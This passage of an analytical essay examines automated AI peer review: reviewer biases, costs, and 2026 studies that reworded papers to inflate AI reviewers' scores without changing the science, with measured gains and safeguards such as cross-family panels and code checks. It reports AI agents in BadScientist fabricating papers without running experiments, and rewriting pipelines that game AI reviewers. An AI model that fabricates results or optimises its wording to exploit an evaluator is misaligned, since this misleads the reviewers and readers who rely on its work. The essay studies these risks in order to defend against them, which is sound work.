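An AI author and an AI reviewer trained on similar data may overlook the same mistakes, as image classifiers of the same design did. In the version of the AI Scientist in the *Nature* article, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the experimental code. OpenAI's o3 proposed ideas and criticised code, GPT-4o guided the tree search and o4-mini reviewed the paper. A fault that OpenAI's models tend to miss could therefore pass every check.

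The 2024 results show no sign of a strong bias toward papers by the reviewer's own model. On the diffusion template, the GPT-4o reviewer gave an average score of 3.70 to papers by GPT-4o and 3.82 to papers by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The developers also ranked Claude first when they read the papers themselves. A mild bias toward GPT-4o could still have narrowed the gap.

A general preference for machine prose would be harder to avoid by changing models. The judges in *Aligning Autoresearch* usually preferred a model's version of a section to the one in the real paper. This bias raises the scores of all machine-written papers, so comparing them with one another can't reveal it. It could also make newer systems appear to approach human quality faster than they do.

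Models also have trouble recognising their own errors. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. In *BadScientist*, a study summarised by Liu and colleagues, AI agents fabricated papers without running real experiments, and the AI reviewers tested accepted up to 82 per cent of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score, so a selector that uses only the score would miss the warning.

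In open-ended research, a reviewer's failure to reward novelty matters as much as its failure to catch errors. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI reviewers emphasised technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than human experts did. In another study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select the proposals they had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. An archive that depended on such a reviewer could fill with competent variations on known work.

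### Cost, consistency and triage

The developers' case for automated review begins with volume, since only automated review could keep up with a system that writes papers continuously. Scientific American reports Clune's estimate that the system needs about 15 hours and $140 to produce a passable paper. In the same article, Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, warns that such papers will probably make conferences' problems much worse. ICLR 2026 already had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews. Automating that many reviews would cost less than $40,000 at the 2024 price of 25 to 50 cents per review.

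Consistency is a weaker argument for trusting the automated reviewer. Combining five reviews reduced the variation in the 2024 reviewer's scores but did not substantially improve its accuracy, presumably because all five came from the same model and had the same blind spots.

The evidence better supports using the newer reviewer for triage, because it rejects few good papers. In the example with 1,000 papers, it would discard 449 and pass 551 to the human committee. If the committee's errors were independent of the reviewer's, the committee would accept about 40 good papers and 80 others. A third of the final selection would be good, up from a quarter without the automated filter, but the filter would discard 8 good papers that the committee would have accepted. This improvement in the selection would shrink if authors learned to write for the filter.

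King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest case for automated reviews. They report that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Other comparisons are mixed. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

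Even if King and Worthington are right, a review can be helpful without giving a reliable decision. An editor can ignore a mistaken comment, but a search acts on whatever score it receives. In the largest deployment so far, the AAAI-26 conference used automated reviews only as advice, adding one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

Wider use could also change how people write and review. Liu and colleagues model this as a game between two populations. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and y the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Writing for acceptance gives an author an advantage of α + βy, and superficial reviewing gives a reviewer an advantage of γ + κx. When β and κ are positive, each practice makes the other more rewarding.

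Suppose α and γ are both −1 and β and κ are both 2. Each practice is then advantageous only if the other has a share above 50 per cent. A community that starts with both shares at 40 per cent moves towards exploratory research and careful reviews, while one that starts at 60 per cent moves the other way under the same rules. These numbers are illustrative, as are those of Liu and colleagues, who do not claim to forecast any conference's behaviour.

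Their model also explains why a partial reform may fail. If a conference rewards careful reviewing enough to lower γ to −1.5, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially only when more than 75 per cent of authors write for acceptance. In the community that starts at 60 per cent, reviewers then begin to take more care while authors continue to shift towards writing for acceptance. The outcome depends on how quickly each group adjusts, and automated writing lets authors adjust very quickly.

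## Papers reworded to raise an AI reviewer's score

Authors have a reason to write for an automated reviewer only if doing so raises their scores. Three studies from 2026 measured the effect by changing how finished papers presented their experiments and results, without altering the experiments or results themselves, and comparing the automated reviewer's scores before and after.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) turn this test into a requirement. An AI reviewer's scores should not systematically rise when the presentation of papers changes but their scientific content does not. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that no one should be able to raise a score easily without improving the science. Both groups consider their condition necessary but not sufficient for automating peer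 review.

### What counts as an unearned gain

A higher score after rewording isn't always a mistake, because reviewers are supposed to value clear writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, define the problem more exactly. Let V(x) be the score that responsible human experts would agree on for a paper x, and f(x) the AI reviewer's score. A reworded version x′ has the same merit as the original if

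|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε allows for the usual noise in human reviewing. The AI reviewer fails if f(x′) is nevertheless much higher than f(x). The part of the gain that the author did not earn is therefore

[f(x′) − f(x)] − [V(x′) − V(x)].

Suppose rewording a paper raises the AI reviewer's score from 4.0 to 5.3 but would raise experts' scores from 4.0 to 4.2. The unearned gain is then 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 points.

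All three studies measured the first bracket but not the second, which would have required people to score the reworded papers. The studies relied instead on indirect evidence that the second bracket was small.

### How much the scores rose

| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Over 500 unpublished preprints | 80 rejected conference papers and 20 journal papers | 60 submissions to ICLR 2026 |
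| Text that could change | Most of the prose | The abstract | The main text |
| Amount of search | Up to 8 rounds | 5 rounds, usually with 4 candidates each | One rewrite |
| Reviewer models | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Average gain, out of 10 | 1.21 | 0.88 and 1.31, counting successes only | 0.45 |

Yang and colleagues used a program to revise papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, leaving all figures, tables, equations, proofs and numerical results unchanged. The program kept a revision only if the reviews improved. The researchers counted a gain of at least one point as a success. The success rate was 87.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 79.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.4 per cent with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, the average score rose from 5.12 to 6.03, on a scale where 5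 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it.

Chance explains little of this. When the noisiest of the three models reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and each version's score was the average of three reviews. If rewording had no effect, the highest-scoring of eight versions would gain only about 0.23 points.

Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5 per cent of a conference paper. They tried three kinds of rewording: one meant to preserve the meaning exactly, one written from a summary of the paper, and one that exaggerated the contribution. They compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the reworded version, and counted a success only if the score rose by a statistically significant amount. Taking the best of the three kinds, rewording succeeded for about 38 per cent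 of the conference papers.

Three tries make it more likely that a paper passes by luck, but if rewording does nothing, at most 15 per cent of papers should pass at a 5 per cent threshold. The average gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini are less representative because they leave out the papers that failed. If the other 62 per cent of papers gained nothing, the averages over all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3.

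Rewording worked best on papers that the AI reviewer had initially rejected. It succeeded for more than half of them, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. It succeeded for fewer than 30 per cent of borderline papers, with an average gain of about 0.75 points. Rewording had less effect on papers from *Nature Communications*, succeeding for 4 of 20 with Gemini 3 Flash and 1 of 20 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads.

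Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its first AI review and had it rewrite the paper once, without any search, for about $0.25. They tested 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewer models, and the gain in the reviewer's score was significant in nearly all of them.

The gains differ between studies roughly as we would expect from how much each one searched for higher-scoring rewrites. In Yang and colleagues' study, a single rewrite of a subset of their own papers raised scores by 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the full procedure raised them by 1.53 and 1.02. Li and colleagues used about 17 times their usual budget on one paper whose score had risen by only half a point, and it rose by another point.

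Gains from rewording have a limit. Yang and colleagues found that scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as testing on only one dataset. The AI reviewers still gave some weight to these gaps.

### Could the reworded papers deserve their scores?

Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that clearer writing was not the main cause. First, the AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation. A new abstract can't make an experiment sounder, although it might help a reader notice that the experiment was already sound.

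Second, they measured fluency by how easily an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict each abstract. The most effective kind of rewording made abstracts slightly less predictable, and the other two kinds made no obvious difference. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the AI reviewers gave smoother prose higher scores. But predictable text isn't necessarily clear, and a precise statement of a new result may be harder to predict than a vague one.

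Yang and colleagues found that reframing a paper's contribution raised its score more than polishing sentences or tidying tables. In one case, the score rose from 3 to 6. The first review criticized the paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The later review criticized this more mildly and also praised the same two datasets as a strength. Three of the first review's six criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder, although the revised paper contained no new experiments. Better explanation could account for some of these changes, but the evidence still came from only two datasets.

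The reviews changed less consistently than the scores. In 15.8 per cent of the rounds in which the score rose, the criticism became harsher, but additional praise apparently outweighed it. This finding relies on comparisons by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers.

A more serious objection is that the rewording may have changed the science. Yang and colleagues showed three annotators 30 pairs of papers without telling them which version was the original. The annotators judged that the scientific content was preserved in only 20 pairs. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), experimental setup averaged 1.93, but conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97.

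Yang and colleagues treat the changed conclusions as a matter of framing and say the core science was preserved. That seems too generous, because a paper's claims are part of its science. But changing the claims doesn't by itself justify a higher score. A careful reviewer should usually lower the soundness score of a paper that claims more on the same evidence. Some of the permitted edits toned down excessive claims, which may deserve a higher score, so the average gain probably includes some real improvements.

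The other two studies have similar weaknesses. Li and colleagues used a language model to check that the first kind of rewording kept the original meaning, and their figure of 38 per cent includes exaggerated abstracts. The most effective kind, though, was the new abstract written from a summary, with instructions to claim nothing the paper didn't support. Baumann and colleagues report that most edits were stylistic, but that some added interpretations with no basis in the experiments. These additions made the papers worse, so the AI reviewers were wrong to reward them.

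Whether human reviewers would respond the same way is unknown. Confident framing also influences people, and a study that tests only AI reviewers can't show that AI reviewers are more easily influenced. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers at least have different weaknesses. A bold introduction may impress one reviewer and irritate another, so no single revision works on everyone. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving the rewritten papers to people.

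Such a test could be small. Researchers could randomly give each expert either the original or the reworded version of a paper. If human scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 25 reviews of each version would be enough to detect a gain of 1.2 points 80% of the time.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses a better control for the AI reviewers' scores. It strengthens and weakens one rhetorical feature at a time, and compares five AI reviewers under standard and strict instructions. If a score rises when the feature is strengthened and falls when it is weakened, the feature is probably responsible. If the score rises both times, the AI reviewer may be giving higher scores to any text that a language model has rewritten. Researchers would still need human scores to find out whether either response is a mistake.

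### Many authors learning from one reviewer

When an AI reviewer reads every submission, anything that raises its score for one paper may work for thousands of others. An author who persuades a human reviewer learns something about one person, who may never review the author's work again. Authors can also share what they learn about the AI reviewer, or sell software that applies it.

Authors don't need access to the conference's AI reviewer, because they could optimize their wording for a public model instead. When Li and colleagues reworded papers to raise one model's scores, the changes often raised another model's scores too, though not as often as they raised the first model's. At $0.25 per paper, rewording all 22,977 papers reviewed at the AAAI-26 conference once would cost less than $6,000.

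Suppose a conference accepts the papers with the highest AI scores, and rewriting adds 0.45 points. If half the authors rewrite, the others fall behind even if their research is just as good. Once everyone rewrites, the advantage disappears, but anyone who stops risks falling behind. The ranking may also have become less accurate, because papers with low initial scores gain more from rewording. This narrows the gap in scores between weak and strong papers, so small scoring errors are more likely to change their order.

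The papers also become more alike. Baumann and colleagues used an embedding model to compare the abstracts and introductions of every pair of their 60 papers. After one rewrite, the average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Part of the increase probably comes from the style of the two models that did the rewriting, and that part would occur with any machine editing. But authors would still have a reason to adopt that style if a reviewer rewarded it.

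Rewording can raise an AI reviewer's score without any intention to deceive. Yang and colleagues also tested a program that revised papers over several rounds without instructions to exploit the AI reviewer. It still raised scores by 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an automated research system with an archive, selection alone could spread wording that suits the AI reviewer, because later papers build on those kept in the archive.

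### How conferences use AI reviews

The danger depends on what a conference does with an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the AAAI-26 trial, which used AI reviews only as advice. The trial's plan ruled out numerical scores and automated decisions, so authors would have no AI score to optimise. Baumann and colleagues summarise a survey in which participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors.

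AI scores had more influence at Agents4Science 2025, a small conference for research by AI systems. Li and colleagues report that three language models reviewed each submission, and that human experts then reviewed those that scored above 4.0. Authors who could raise a paper's score above 4.0 would have gained a review by human experts, though not automatic acceptance.

Other conferences give AI a supporting role:

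- NeurIPS is running a randomized experiment in 2026, in which reviewers work without help, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. Baumann and colleagues add that area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. Outside such approved uses, NeurIPS doesn't allow reviewers to share submissions with language models.
- EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviewers, and the AI reviews play no part in decisions. University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes the accompanying study of their usefulness and factual accuracy.
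- ICML offered AI feedback to authors before its 2026 deadline, on about 4,500 papers, and kept it separate from peer review.
- ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a tool that flags possible problems in human reviews and leaves the judgement to people.

Reviewers' unofficial use of language models is harder to control. A detection company classified 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, although such detectors make mistakes. ICML let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited use. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, broke the ban their writers had agreed to. ICML's detection method could catch only careless reviewers who gave the paper to a language model and copied the output. Some papers'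 scores may therefore depend on a language model's opinion even at a conference that does not officially use AI scores.

### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Asking the same model for several reviews is easy but doesn't protect against rewording. Yang and colleagues averaged three reviews per version, and Li and colleagues compared two sets of eight, but scores still rose in both studies. Li and colleagues also found that repeated reviews often agreed more closely after rewording, so an editor who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the inflated score more.

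Using a model from another family helps more. Yang and colleagues took papers revised for one AI reviewer and had the other AI reviewers score them. The table gives the average score gains.

| Model the revision was optimized for | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4 | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
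| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the same model guided the revision and scored the result, and 0.57 when the two models came from different companies. Scoring with a model from another company would therefore have removed more than half of the gain, as long as authors had not optimized for that model too. None of the three studies optimized papers against a mixed panel of models. The ensemble of image classifiers suggests that a panel would be harder to game, but that a long enough search would still find papers that score well with all its members.

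A mixed panel may also provide fewer independent opinions than it appears. Baumann and colleagues found that scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores, so much of what the models agree on is not what human reviewers value. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) also found that extra checks for fabrication were barely better than chance at detecting unsound papers.

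Checking code and data works better. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, a language model was much better at finding hidden faults when it had access to logs and code, although that audit didn't involve reworded papers. If part of a reviewer's score depends on whether the code produces the reported results, rewording the paper can't change that part.

At most conferences, people make the final decision. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time, but the higher average AI score only 71 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that the human scores measured quality better, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more. Averaging over more reviews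 also makes a score less noisy.

It's also unclear how well human decision-makers correct for an inflated AI review. Li and colleagues warn that such a review could move an area chair from rejection towards acceptance, but they didn't test this with area chairs. If people tend to adopt the AI's assessment, leaving the final decision to a human would protect less against inflated reviews than it seems to.

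### Proposals without a test

Yang and colleagues recommend testing every AI reviewer with changes that affect only a paper's presentation before the reviewer influences decisions, and they have released their papers and procedure for this purpose. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to run similar tests, show that error-detection tools rarely raise false alarms, and publish the instructions and model versions they use. As with any fixed benchmark, developers could train a reviewer to ignore the particular edits in a published test, leaving a gap similar to the one that remained after the image classifiers were retrained.

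Publishing an AI reviewer's instructions probably adds little to the risk of authors gaming it, since Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both raised scores without relying on the instructions. But outside researchers need them to repeat a conference's tests.

Yang and colleagues also propose that an AI reviewer first score a paper's methods, experiments and results, and only then score how well the paper presents them. Clearer prose could earn credit only in the second score. They haven't built or tested such a reviewer. The first stage would still rely on written descriptions of the methods and results, which authors can also reword, so the separation would work best where the reviewer could examine the data and code directly.
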